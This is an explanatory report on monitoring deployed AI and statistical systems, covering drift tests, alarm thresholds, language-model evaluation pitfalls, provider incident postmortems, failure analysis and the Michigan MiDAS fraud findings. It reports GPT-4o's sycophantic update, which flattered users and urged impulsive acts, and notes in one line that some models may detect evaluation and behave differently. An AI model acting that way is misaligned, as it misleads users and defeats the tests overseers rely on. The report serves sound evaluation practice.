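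The data fell into two groups, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The sensitivity of random forest models fell into nearly the same groups, 2008–2013 and 2014–2019, and models generally did best on years from the same group as their training data. Twenty-three of the 24 comparisons between the data groups and the performance groups were statistically significant. The researchers attribute the break mainly to the hospital's switch from ICD-9, an international system of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. The break was still visible after they grouped both sets of codes into common chapters.

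The count makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because it comes from only 12 years, one major break and one hospital. The test treats the years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so any two things that change steadily will tend to split into an early and a late group. The anonymised dates can also be a year out, though the conclusions held when the researchers used three-year groups. The study gives a hospital good reason to retest its models after a coding change, but it doesn't establish that input shifts in general lead to worse performance.

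*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) reports a large shift in the data with no visible loss in model performance. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken between 2016 and 2020, and a model for detecting 14 conditions. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave of COVID-19 and its end, both with a delay, but the model's average AUROC hardly changed.

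That stability partly reflects how the researchers measured performance. AUROC averaged over 14 conditions can hide a change in one of them, and when the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients, results for single conditions were more sensitive than averages. The answers used to score the model came from software that read the radiologists' reports, which might be less accurate for a new disease. The study therefore shows that a hospital can have a real, medically obvious shift without a drop in its headline measure, but it doesn't prove that the model was safe during the pandemic.

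A monitor may need thousands of images to detect a change in the data. When Kore and colleagues raised the proportion of men in samples of 500 X-rays, the monitor's results never came close to statistical significance. With samples of 4,000, they reached significance only after a 40% increase. A small hospital might need months to collect that many X-rays.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly, also on chest X-rays. They altered a model's internal representation of the images (the list of numbers from which it calculates its outputs) in directions that its final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An alarm monitoring the representation sounded in all six trials, while one monitoring the outputs never did.

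The researchers then applied 30 ordinary distortions, such as blur and changes in brightness, to images for two models. The representation alarm sounded for 97% of the model-distortion pairs and the output alarm for 52%. One measure of harm was the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Changes in the representation predicted the rise in Brier score no better than guessing the average rise, while three measures of change in the outputs did better. But a representation measure best predicted losses in AUROC, so no single alarm was best for every kind of harm. The distortions were artificial, and both models had scored below the researchers' preset quality standard. The trials with unchanged outputs don't depend on the models' quality, and they gave the same result with two better models.

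An input alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, but seldom to switch anything off. It can justify checking the data feed and paying to find the correct answers for a few cases. Kore and colleagues add that it can reveal an outdated audit. Suppose the benefits office audits 90 online claims and 10 paper ones each month because claims once arrived in that ratio, and its software gets 8% of online claims and 20% of paper claims wrong. The audit gives an error rate of 9.2%. If the ratio reverses and the auditor keeps the old quotas, the audit will still give 9.2% when the real rate is 18.8%.

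### The case for formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with a planned series of statistical tests. They cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. The hospital would first test whether the data have changed. If they have, it would test whether performance has fallen, and if so, look for the patients affected. Every test would have a stated error rate, so that another team could reproduce the decision and a regulator could inspect it.

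They propose two tests of performance. With M₀ for performance before deployment and M₁ for performance now, the first sounds an alarm if there is good evidence that

M₀ − M₁ > tolerated fall

and the second if there is good evidence that

M₁ < required minimum

Suppose the lender approved its system at a sensitivity of 70%, tolerates a fall of 5 points and requires at least 60%. If sensitivity is now 63%, it has fallen 7 points but is still above the minimum, so checking only the minimum would miss the problem. The lender also needs the minimum, because if it resets the baseline with every new version, sensitivity could fall 4 points each time without ever exceeding the 5-point limit.

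Starting with a test of the data can miss concept drift, which can leave the inputs unchanged. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept drift, but it needs true outcomes. It is safer to measure performance on a schedule as well.

The main objection is that few sites have enough true outcomes, or a statistician to choose among a dozen tests. Dolin and colleagues call the shortage of outcomes an open problem. A lender needs about 136 defaults to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A lender with 50 defaults a month would need less than three months of loans, while the credit union with two or three a month would need about four and a half years of them.

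A shortage of data limits what small organisations can learn from a formal test, but informal checks have the same limit. A manager who glances at three defaults a month has no more evidence than a formal test of those three defaults would use. The test at least shows how little they reveal. A small site should report its result together with the smallest fall in performance that its monitor could probably detect. Otherwise, readers may take the absence of an alarm as evidence that performance hasn't fallen.

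Some of the methods are also simple enough for a spreadsheet. Dolin and colleagues describe control charts, which factories have used since the 1930s to monitor production. At 70% sensitivity, the lender's system misses about 15 of 50 defaults a month. A basic chart sounds an alarm when a month's misses are three standard deviations above normal, which here means 25. If sensitivity falls to 60%, the system will miss about 20 a month, and the chart will take ten months on average to sound an alarm.

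A cumulative sum chart adds up smaller excesses:

S = the larger of 0 and (previous S + misses − 15 − 2.5)

The 2.5 is an allowance for ordinary variation. With 20 misses every month, S rises by 2.5 a month and passes an alarm line of 10 in the fifth month. Each chart would give a false alarm only once every few decades. The charts assume a stable default count and still depend on the six-month-old outcomes, but they don't require a specialist.

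### Setting the threshold from costs

The customary 5% and 0.10 say nothing about what an alarm costs. Suppose a false alarm costs the lender £4,000 in analysts' time. A real failure lowers sensitivity from 70% to 50%, so the system misses ten more defaults a month, at a loss of £2,000 each. Waiting another month then costs £20,000 if the failure is real. Investigating is worthwhile when the probability of a real failure is above

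4,000 / (4,000 + 20,000) ≈ 17%

If failures happen once in four years, the chance that one begins in a given month is about 2%. If a single test that catches 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm, the probability of a failure rises to about 25%, and the lender should investigate. If the alarm comes from the set of 20 tests, which has a 64% false-alarm rate, the probability is only about 3%, even if the set catches every failure. The lender should be at least 83% sure of a failure before switching the system off if doing so needlessly would cost £100,000.

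The same costs can fix the alarm line. The table assumes that the lender counts missed defaults among 50 each month.

| Alarm if the system misses at least | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the failure at each monthly reading | Yearly cost of false alarms | Yearly cost of late alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.7 | 97% | £6,700 | £200 | £6,900 |
| 21 | 0.6 | 90% | £2,300 | £600 | £2,900 |
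| 23 | 0.15 | 76% | £600 | £1,600 | £2,200 |
| 25 | 0.03 | 56% | £100 | £4,000 | £4,100 |

A line of 23 costs the least of these. If each month of failure cost ten times as much, the best line would be about 20, and the lender should accept roughly one false alarm a year. These costs are guesses, and a hospital would also have to weigh harm that nobody can price exactly. Even a rough estimate of how much worse a month of failure is than a false alarm is a better basis for the line than convention, because the people responsible can see the estimate and argue about it.

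The table leaves out the six-month wait for outcomes, during which a failure costs this lender £120,000 whatever line it chooses. An organisation that can't tolerate a delay that long can't rely on final outcomes alone. It also has to monitor inputs, outputs and early proxies, and accept more false alarms. Where an expert can establish the right answer now, the number of cases to check depends on how long a delay is tolerable. The benefits office needs to check around 30 claims a week to catch an error rate of 30% within about two weeks, and around 175 a week to catch a rate of 20% as quickly.

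### Alarms for subgroups

An alarm based on overall performance can miss a system's complete failure for a small group. If the lender's system no longer caught any defaults by self-employed borrowers, who account for five of the 50 defaults each month, overall sensitivity would fall only from 70% to 63%, well within normal monthly variation. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing whether errors have become concentrated in particular kinds of cases, even when the average is steady.

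Separate alarms for each group bring back the problem of many tests. With ten groups tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The standard correction would test each group at 0.5%, which makes real declines harder to detect, especially in the smallest groups. Over six months, the lender has 30 defaults by self-employed borrowers and expects to miss nine. At the 5% level, 14 misses trigger the alarm, which has a 71% chance of catching a fall in sensitivity from 70% to 50%. At 0.5%, the alarm requires 17 misses, and that chance drops to 29%.

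The same rule doesn't protect every group equally, either. In the Canadian X-ray study, the monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in those over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. The lender would do better to choose in advance a few groups that an error would hurt most or that the approval test covered least. It can then keep the 5% level for those groups and treat an alarm as a reason to read the files of the 14 borrowers, which an analyst can do in an afternoon.

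## What changes when the system is built on a language model?

A language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it summarise a letter or answer a question. Suppose the benefits office adds an assistant built on one. The assistant reads a claimant's letter, looks up the rules and drafts a reply stating the amount the claimant should receive and the deadline for an appeal. A caseworker checks the draft before sending it.

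The office still needs recent cases and random checks, but four things make testing harder. The provider that rents the model to the office can change it without asking. The correct reply changes whenever the rules do. The model's training data may have included published test questions and their answers. And the output is a page of prose, so marking it takes more than comparing a score with a recorded outcome.

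### The provider can change the model

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within a year of its launch. The name stayed the same, so an organisation that tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT in June and again in December may have tested two different models. Providers often also sell dated versions, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, which let a deployer keep the model it tested until the provider withdraws it.

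A dated version doesn't protect against changes to the software around the model. In spring 2026 Anthropic made three such changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, and described them in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | Introduced | What users noticed | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to cut delays | 4 March | Less intelligent answers | 7 April |
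| Deletion of old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March | Forgetfulness and repetition | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | Worse code | 20 April |

Only the second was a programming error, which made the software delete the old reasoning at every turn instead of just once. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop was found only later, in one test from a broader set.

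Companies that sent requests directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected, but those that used the finished product got worse results from a model with the same name. Some could do little about it. Nine days before Anthropic published its explanation, Fortune (2026) reported that Pro subscribers to two related products couldn't change the lower reasoning setting.

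The office's assistant has the same parts as Claude Code, although Claude Code writes software rather than deciding benefit claims. For testing, the assistant's "version" consists of the model, settings, standing instructions, stored guidance and the software that connects them. The office should record all of these with every test score and repeat its tests when any of them changes.

### Answer keys that expire

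The correct answer to a question such as "What is the most populated country in the world?" can change over time. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a popular test set that still gave China, so a model that correctly answered India would be marked wrong. They picked out the time-sensitive questions in five widely used test sets, looked up the current answers online and compared them with the answer keys. They then put the questions to eight language models.

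| Test set | Year | Time-sensitive answers out of date in July 2025 | Current answers marked wrong, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 11–22% |

Both columns show percentages of the time-sensitive questions only. The oldest test set is not the most outdated, so age alone is a poor guide to which answer keys need checking.

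These figures are rough. When people reviewed a sample of the looked-up answers, about 90% accurately reflected the evidence the search found, so search errors probably make some answers look outdated. BoolQ's 64% is especially doubtful because its questions are yes-or-no, and random guesses would disagree with the answer key only half the time.

The misgrading rates may also be inflated for two of the tested models, because those models helped to produce the "current" answers. GPT-4o-mini extracted answers from the search results, and Qwen2.5-14B helped decide whether to search further. One of these two models has the highest misgrading rate on every test set. Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are more likely to give up-to-date answers, but Llama-3.2-3B is newer than GPT-4o-mini and had much lower rates. The study also left out the largest models. It shows convincingly that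 correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is old, but not how often this happens to the models that organisations now use.

Even a small number of outdated answers in the answer key can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the office has 500 test questions, and new benefit rates in April change the correct answers to 40 of them. The old model answers those 40 by the old rules and gets 410 of the other 460 right. The new model answers all 40 by the new rules and gets 420 of the others right. With the old answer key, the old model scores 450 and the new model 420. With an updated key, the old model scores 410 and the new model 460.

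| | Score on the old key | Score on the corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 82% |
| New model | 84% | 92% |

An office that had not updated its key would reject the better model.

Old documents can make the model itself give outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without it. Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current facts more often than the old answer key by 2.7 percentage points without the passages, but matched the old key more often by 12.2 points with them. The office's assistant also relies on stored text when it looks up the rules. If the office forgets to replace last year's guidance and also wrote its answer key from that guidance, the assistant will quote last year's amount and the test will mark it correct.

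Each answer in the key should therefore list the rule it depends on and the date someone last checked it. When a rule changes, the office can find every affected answer, and a caseworker can redo each one directly from the new rule. The old answers may still be worth keeping, with their dates, because a claim backdated to March may fall under the March rates.

### Questions the model has already seen

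Language models learn from text collected from the internet, which includes published test questions and discussions of their answers. A model that has seen a question may repeat the answer without being able to solve similar problems. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that began in 2024, is meant to prevent this. It records the publication date of each problem it collects from programming contests, so that an evaluator can use only problems published after a model's training cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data.

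The dates also helped expose leaks. *LiveCodeBench*, an online reference article from systems-analysis.ru, reports that several models' scores in the original study fell abruptly around their cut-offs. DeepSeek-Coder did worse on problems from the contest site LeetCode published after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those published after its late-2023 cut-off. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, changed much more smoothly. This suggests the models had learned some LeetCode answers in training, although the newer problems may also have been harder or different in style.

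A date filter depends on an accurate cut-off date for the model's training data. A provider may not disclose that date, or may give the date for the first stage of training and then use newer text in a later stage. A model that can search the web while it works may find the answer however recent the question is.

The collection must also keep growing, and LiveCodeBench's public collection seems to have stopped. As of July 2026 its newest problems dated from April 2025, so a model with a later cut-off could have been trained on all 1,055. The test has also become too easy. In the original study, GPT-4o solved 42% of a smaller, earlier selection. On *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a results page from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, the top score on 1 September was 90.5%, and the ten best models were within 3 points of each other. A score of 90% on 1,055 problems has a margin of error of about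 2 points, so the test can barely separate them, and Vals AI has archived it. Other researchers have started new collections. For *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), for example, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues keep adding problems from international contests and have olympiad medallists classify each one.

LiveBench, which covers mathematics, reasoning, language and other skills, regularly replaces its questions. In 2024, *LiveBench* described a plan to add and update questions every month and to release all of them. According to Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a guide to running the test, the whole set now changes every six months and the newest questions stay private for a while. The paper's title now makes a weaker claim too, having changed from "contamination-free" to "contamination-limited".

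These public tests can help the benefits office shortlist models, but they contain no letters from claimants. For the final choice, the office needs a private test set taken from its own work. It could draw 300 letters at random from the past two months, remove the names and have caseworkers write down what each reply must contain. Real letters have spelling mistakes, missing pages and two questions in one sentence, which invented letters tend to lack.

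A private test set can still leak, because the office sends the letters to the provider whenever it runs the test. The office's contract should forbid the provider from training on them, and the office should keep the answers on its own computers. Replacing part of the set every few months limits the damage if these precautions fail.

### Using one model to grade another

Prose is easiest to grade when it contains a checkable fact. Ordinary software can check a draft for the correct amount and appeal deadline. LiveBench uses only questions with objective answers for this reason. The conference version of *LiveBench* warns that both human and model judges can introduce significant biases and break down on hard questions.

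Checking numbers and dates doesn't catch every fault. A draft can state the right amount and still ignore the claimant's main question. Someone has to read the draft to catch faults like this, and a second language model can do much of the reading. The office gives this grader the letter, the current rule, the draft and a short list of questions, such as whether the draft explains how to appeal.

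Before relying on the grader, the office compares its verdicts with people's. Two caseworkers should first mark some drafts separately, because their disagreements limit how well any grader can do. Suppose they settle on a verdict for each of 200 drafts, and the grader then marks the same drafts.

| | Grader fails the draft | Grader passes the draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers find it wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
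| Caseworkers find it right | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The grader agrees with the caseworkers on 183 drafts, or 91.5%. That sounds good until you notice that a grader that passed everything would agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the grader failed the same share of drafts at random, the expected agreement would be 81.6%. This is the chance agreement, and it gives a kappa of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table also shows that the grader misses 8 of the 20 bad drafts, which is more useful for the office to know.

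The grader's overall figure hides this. It fails 21 of the 200 drafts, or 10.5%, which is close to the true error rate of 10%, but only because its false alarms roughly replace the errors it misses. If a new version of the assistant gets 20% of drafts wrong and the grader still catches 60% of bad drafts and wrongly fails 5% of good ones, it will report

0.60 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 16%

The error rate has doubled, but the reported rate has risen by only about 50%. Worse, the new version may make different mistakes. If its wrong drafts are worded so confidently that the grader catches only 30% of them, the reported rate will be 10%, and the new version will look slightly better than the old one.

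The office therefore has to recheck the grader on the new version's drafts whenever the assistant changes. If it picks those drafts at random, it can use the prediction-powered method described earlier to correct the grader's error rate. Zhang and colleagues applied the method with a language model as the judge, and they allow any model to fill that role, including the one under test.

The office needs a different check when it changes the grader. It can keep the 200 drafts and the caseworkers' verdicts on them, and have the new grader mark the same drafts. Any difference from the old grader's results then comes from the change of grader. If the office replaced the assistant and the grader in the same week and skipped this check, it couldn't tell which one had changed the score.

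### An acceptance test for a new version

An organisation may have to write its own procedure for accepting a new version. A US bank, for instance, can't simply adopt the Federal Reserve's model-risk guidance, which excludes generative AI. After writing down the pass marks, the benefits office could proceed as follows.

1. **Fixed cases.** Run the old and new versions on the same frozen test set, and have a caseworker read every pair of drafts on which the verdicts differ. Run the list of past failures separately, to see whether any have come back.
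2. **Recent cases.** Run both versions on the latest private letters, with answers checked against the current rules. The frozen set can't show how either version handles a rule that began last month.
3. **Repeated runs.** Run each letter five times, because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Count the letters that produce a bad draft at least once as well as the average error rate.
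4. **Limited release.** Send 5% of incoming letters to the new version and have caseworkers check every draft. Rao and colleagues add a further reason to measure in use: some models can detect that they are being evaluated and may behave differently when they do. If the first 300 drafts contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, so the office should increase the share gradually.
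5. **Rollback.** Keep the old version ready, together with its instructions and stored guidance, and practise switching back. Decide beforehand who can order the switch and what result will trigger it. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, caseworkers need to be able to write the replies themselves.

Repeated runs are cheap because nobody has to write new answers, but they are a weak substitute for new letters. With m letters and k runs of each, the margin of error on the average is about

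1.96 × √((B + W/k) / m)

where B is how much the success rate varies between letters and W is the average variation between runs of the same letter, both measured as variances. Suppose 80% of letters always get a correct draft and the other 20% get one half the time, for an average of 90%. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.05. With 300 letters, one run each gives a margin of 3.4 points and five runs give 2.5. Running 1,500 different letters once each would give 1.5.

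The average doesn't show how many different letters fail across the five runs. A single run of those 300 letters would produce about 30 bad drafts, and the office might conclude that it had 30 difficult letters. But after five runs, about 58 letters would have failed at least once.

### Failures that the providers' own tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of updates that passed extensive tests but made their products worse. These accounts are self-reported and concern general assistants used by the public, but they give more detail about missed failures than providers usually disclose.

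OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, in that it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, its scores on OpenAI's fixed test sets were generally good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the users had responded well.

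One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI also looks at these ratings in its trials with users, so the trials are poorly suited to detecting when training on the ratings has made the model too agreeable.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. VentureBeat (2025) reports that widespread complaints preceded the rollback. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process, treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when the numbers look good, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected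 the effect to be small, so an organisation that relied on ChatGPT had no cue to repeat its own tests.

Anthropic took much longer to find three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) dates the first to 5 August 2025, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer documents. Two more faults followed in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other was in a shortcut for finding the most probable next words, which occasionally dropped the most probable one. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed it, thinking they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

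Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August and deployed the main fixes between 2 and 12 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

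The first fault was also very hard to detect from an average. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change sent more traffic to the wrong servers. Two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16%. If a normal request fails 5% of the time and a misdirected one fails 50% of the time, misdirecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate from 5% to just under 5.4%. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate would then need about 23,000 checked answers for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. When 16% of requests are misdirected, the failure rate rises to about 12%, and about 80 answers are enough.

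The failures were less evenly spread than this calculation assumes. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a few people had repeated failures and most had none. Counting failures by user or by conversation could reveal this clustering much sooner than counting them overall. Exposure also depended on which service customers used to reach the model. Misdirected requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A deployer should therefore run its tests through the same service that handles its live requests.

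Anthropic responded by developing tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live systems. It also asked users to keep sending reports, because their specific examples had helped engineers isolate the faults. In its spring 2026 account of Claude Code, Anthropic again credited users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce.

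## How do staff and affected people find failures that the statistics miss?

Caseworkers, loan analysts and applicants notice things that nobody thought to measure, as did the users who sent examples to Anthropic. Before launch, an organisation can also ask the people who do the work how each step could go wrong.

### Listing failures before launch

The usual method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe it as a tool of the aerospace and car industries that hospitals have used since the early 1990s. A team drawn from several jobs maps the process as a flowchart and lists the ways each step can fail, with the causes and effects. It then scores the failures and recommends changes. It should also write down how someone would notice each failure and who would act. Three of the lender's rows might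 look like this:

| Failure | Effect | How someone would notice | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing input: the feed of missed payments stops, and the software fills the gap with zeros | Risky borrowers look safe, and their loans skip review | A daily count of empty fields, or an analyst who knows a borrower is in arrears | The data team repairs the feed and rescores the loans |
| Changed product: the longest loan goes from three years to seven | The model has never seen a seven-year loan and may underestimate its risk | The product team must tell the model's owner before the change | The model's owner sends all longer loans to review until there is evidence about them |
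| Misread output: a new analyst takes a 12% risk of default for a 12% chance of repayment | The analyst refuses good applicants and approves bad ones | A supervisor compares decisions with scores, or refused applicants complain | The supervisor reopens the decisions and has the screen relabelled |

No test of the model would reveal the misread score, because the score is correct.

Teams usually rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings to get a "risk priority number". Suppose the lender rates the misread output 3, 8 and 8, and the missing input 8, 3 and 8. Both come to 192, even though the missing input is much more severe and less likely. If the team then raises both severity ratings by one point, the misread output rises to 256 but the missing input only to 216.

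These scales are ordinal, meaning they give an order but no distances. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product of the scores has no clear meaning. Shebl and colleagues add that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different products.

The lender can keep the list of failures without multiplying their ratings. *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how trial drugs are handled, calculated the products but also picked out every failure with the top severity rating, whatever its product. The lender can also use records to replace some of the guesswork. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores* uses a radiotherapy clinic's quality-control data to estimate how often failures occur and how often staff catch them.

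Even a careful team will miss some failures. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the teams' lists of possible failures with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. The sample was small, with only 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, an ordinary failure that staff reported more often than any other but neither team had listed.

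### Six signals from use

Once a system is running, people produce several kinds of evidence about it, each with its own blind spot.

| Signal | What it can detect | Whom it leaves out | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrides | Outputs that look wrong to someone who knows the work | People whose cases staff never open, such as borrowers scored below 10% | The rate can fall because staff have stopped checking |
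| Complaints | Harm or confusion that nobody thought to measure | People who don't know that software was involved, or can't spare the time | Some groups complain more readily than others |
| Appeals | Wrong decisions, often with new facts | People who miss the deadline or never understood the letter | A reversal may depend on facts the system never had |
| Near misses | Faults that someone caught before they did harm | People in cases where nobody caught the fault | More reports may only mean that staff report more |
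| Audits of random cases | Errors affecting people who never complain | Small groups, who rarely fall into the sample | The auditor may trust the same faulty record |
| Outside researchers | Problems the organisation didn't look for or didn't publish | People affected by systems whose data they can't get | They often search for failures, so their finds don't give a rate |

### What an override rate can hide

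A high override rate can mean that the software is poor or that staff are ignoring good advice. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviewed 23 studies of the warnings that hospital software gives doctors when they prescribe. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Someone has to read a sample of the overridden cases to learn which explanation is right.

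Some overrides reveal a design fault. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert about checking a patient's medicines on admission to hospital. The alert also went off by mistake when outpatient doctors opened the record, and those doctors were right to dismiss it.

The override rate also depends on how senior the doctors are and how severe the cases are. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, a study of 102,887 emergency-department alerts, residents (doctors in training) overrode 64% and senior faculty 56%. Doctors overrode 69% of alerts for the least severe cases and 57% for the most severe. A new rota could therefore change the rate even if the software stayed the same.

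A falling correction rate can be more dangerous than a high one, because staff may be missing more errors. Suppose 10% of the benefits assistant's drafts are wrong and caseworkers correct nine in ten of those. They therefore change 9% of all drafts, and 1% go out wrong. A year later, 20% of drafts are wrong, but the caseworkers have got used to approving them and correct only two in five. They change 8% of drafts, so the assistant appears to have improved slightly, but 12% of letters now go out wrong.

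There is some evidence that people check less over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents. Over time, they approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. The paper favours habit as the explanation but can't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found habituation in reviewers' behaviour, though the language of their reviews did not deteriorate. Approval rates in that study followed a steady trend without sudden breaks, so an alarm that compares one month with the last could easily miss it.

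Judges may behave differently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which automated recommendations influenced judges less over time. So an organisation has to check what its own staff are doing. The benefits office can have a second caseworker reread a random sample of approved drafts. It can also ask caseworkers to work out the amount themselves before they see the draft, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists under "pre-commitment". Doing this for every letter would remove much of the assistant's benefit, but one letter in 20 might be enough to show whether caseworkers are still checking the drafts.

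### Turning complaints into evidence

A lender that asks for feedback in a pop-up window will get a poor sample. A participant in the workshops for Rao and colleagues' report expected people to ignore such surveys or answer only when they were unhappy. Social media over-represents faults that affect many people and make entertaining posts. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out that complaints about GPT-4o's flattery spread quickly because it affected nearly everyone and made funny posts. Complaints about a fault that affected only borrowers with two surnames would not spread like that.

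One proposal is to collect reports about a system in one place, look for patterns, and act when certain patterns appear. A hospital might learn this way that its AI scribe, which drafts appointment notes, tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule, even if no single doctor had noticed the pattern.

A pattern can also show who is being harmed. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who use the system. Suppose people who apply through the car dealer's website make up 20% of the lender's applicants but send 45% of the complaints. They are over-represented by a factor of 2.25. Part of the excess may come from a greater readiness to complain. If the lender is confident that their ratio of complaints to actual harm is at most 1.25 times the average,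 then

relative risk of harm ≥ 2.25 / 1.25 = 1.8

These applicants suffer harm at least 80% more often than the average applicant, though with few complaints the lender also has to allow for chance. If these applicants' ratio could be 2.25 times the average, the complaints prove nothing about harm. The lender can't learn this ratio from the complaints, so it needs an outside check, such as an audit of random cases from each source.

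The researchers tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. They processed the reports in the order they arrived, and their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the test and how strict it was. Later studies confirmed that young men were at higher risk. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, while a lender reading its first hundred complaints wouldn't know which problem to look for.

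### Michigan's fraud findings

Appeals carry more weight than complaints because someone independent examines the decision. But they are a bad way to measure how many decisions are wrong, as the case of Michigan's unemployment agency shows. In October 2013 the agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS was an automated information system, not a modern model trained on past cases. Until August 2015 it could find a claimant guilty of fraud and impose a penalty without any staff being involved.

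The state later reviewed the unappealed fraud findings from that period. The figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), and the numbers of reversed findings are calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
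| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 44,000 |

Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases. Even if all those findings had been wrong, counting appeals would have revealed about a tenth of the errors.

According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a state audit found that in 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they couldn't appeal in time. This kept the number of appeals down, but the queue was still a visible warning. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the queue of appeals of all kinds peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped letting the computer decide alone.

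Some sources give error rates for MiDAS above 85%, but they describe different groups of cases. The 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) comes from an early review of some of the findings. Open Minds gives 92% because fraud was upheld in only 8% of appeals, and people with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal. The 85% is the best figure for computer-only findings that nobody appealed, since it covers all of them.

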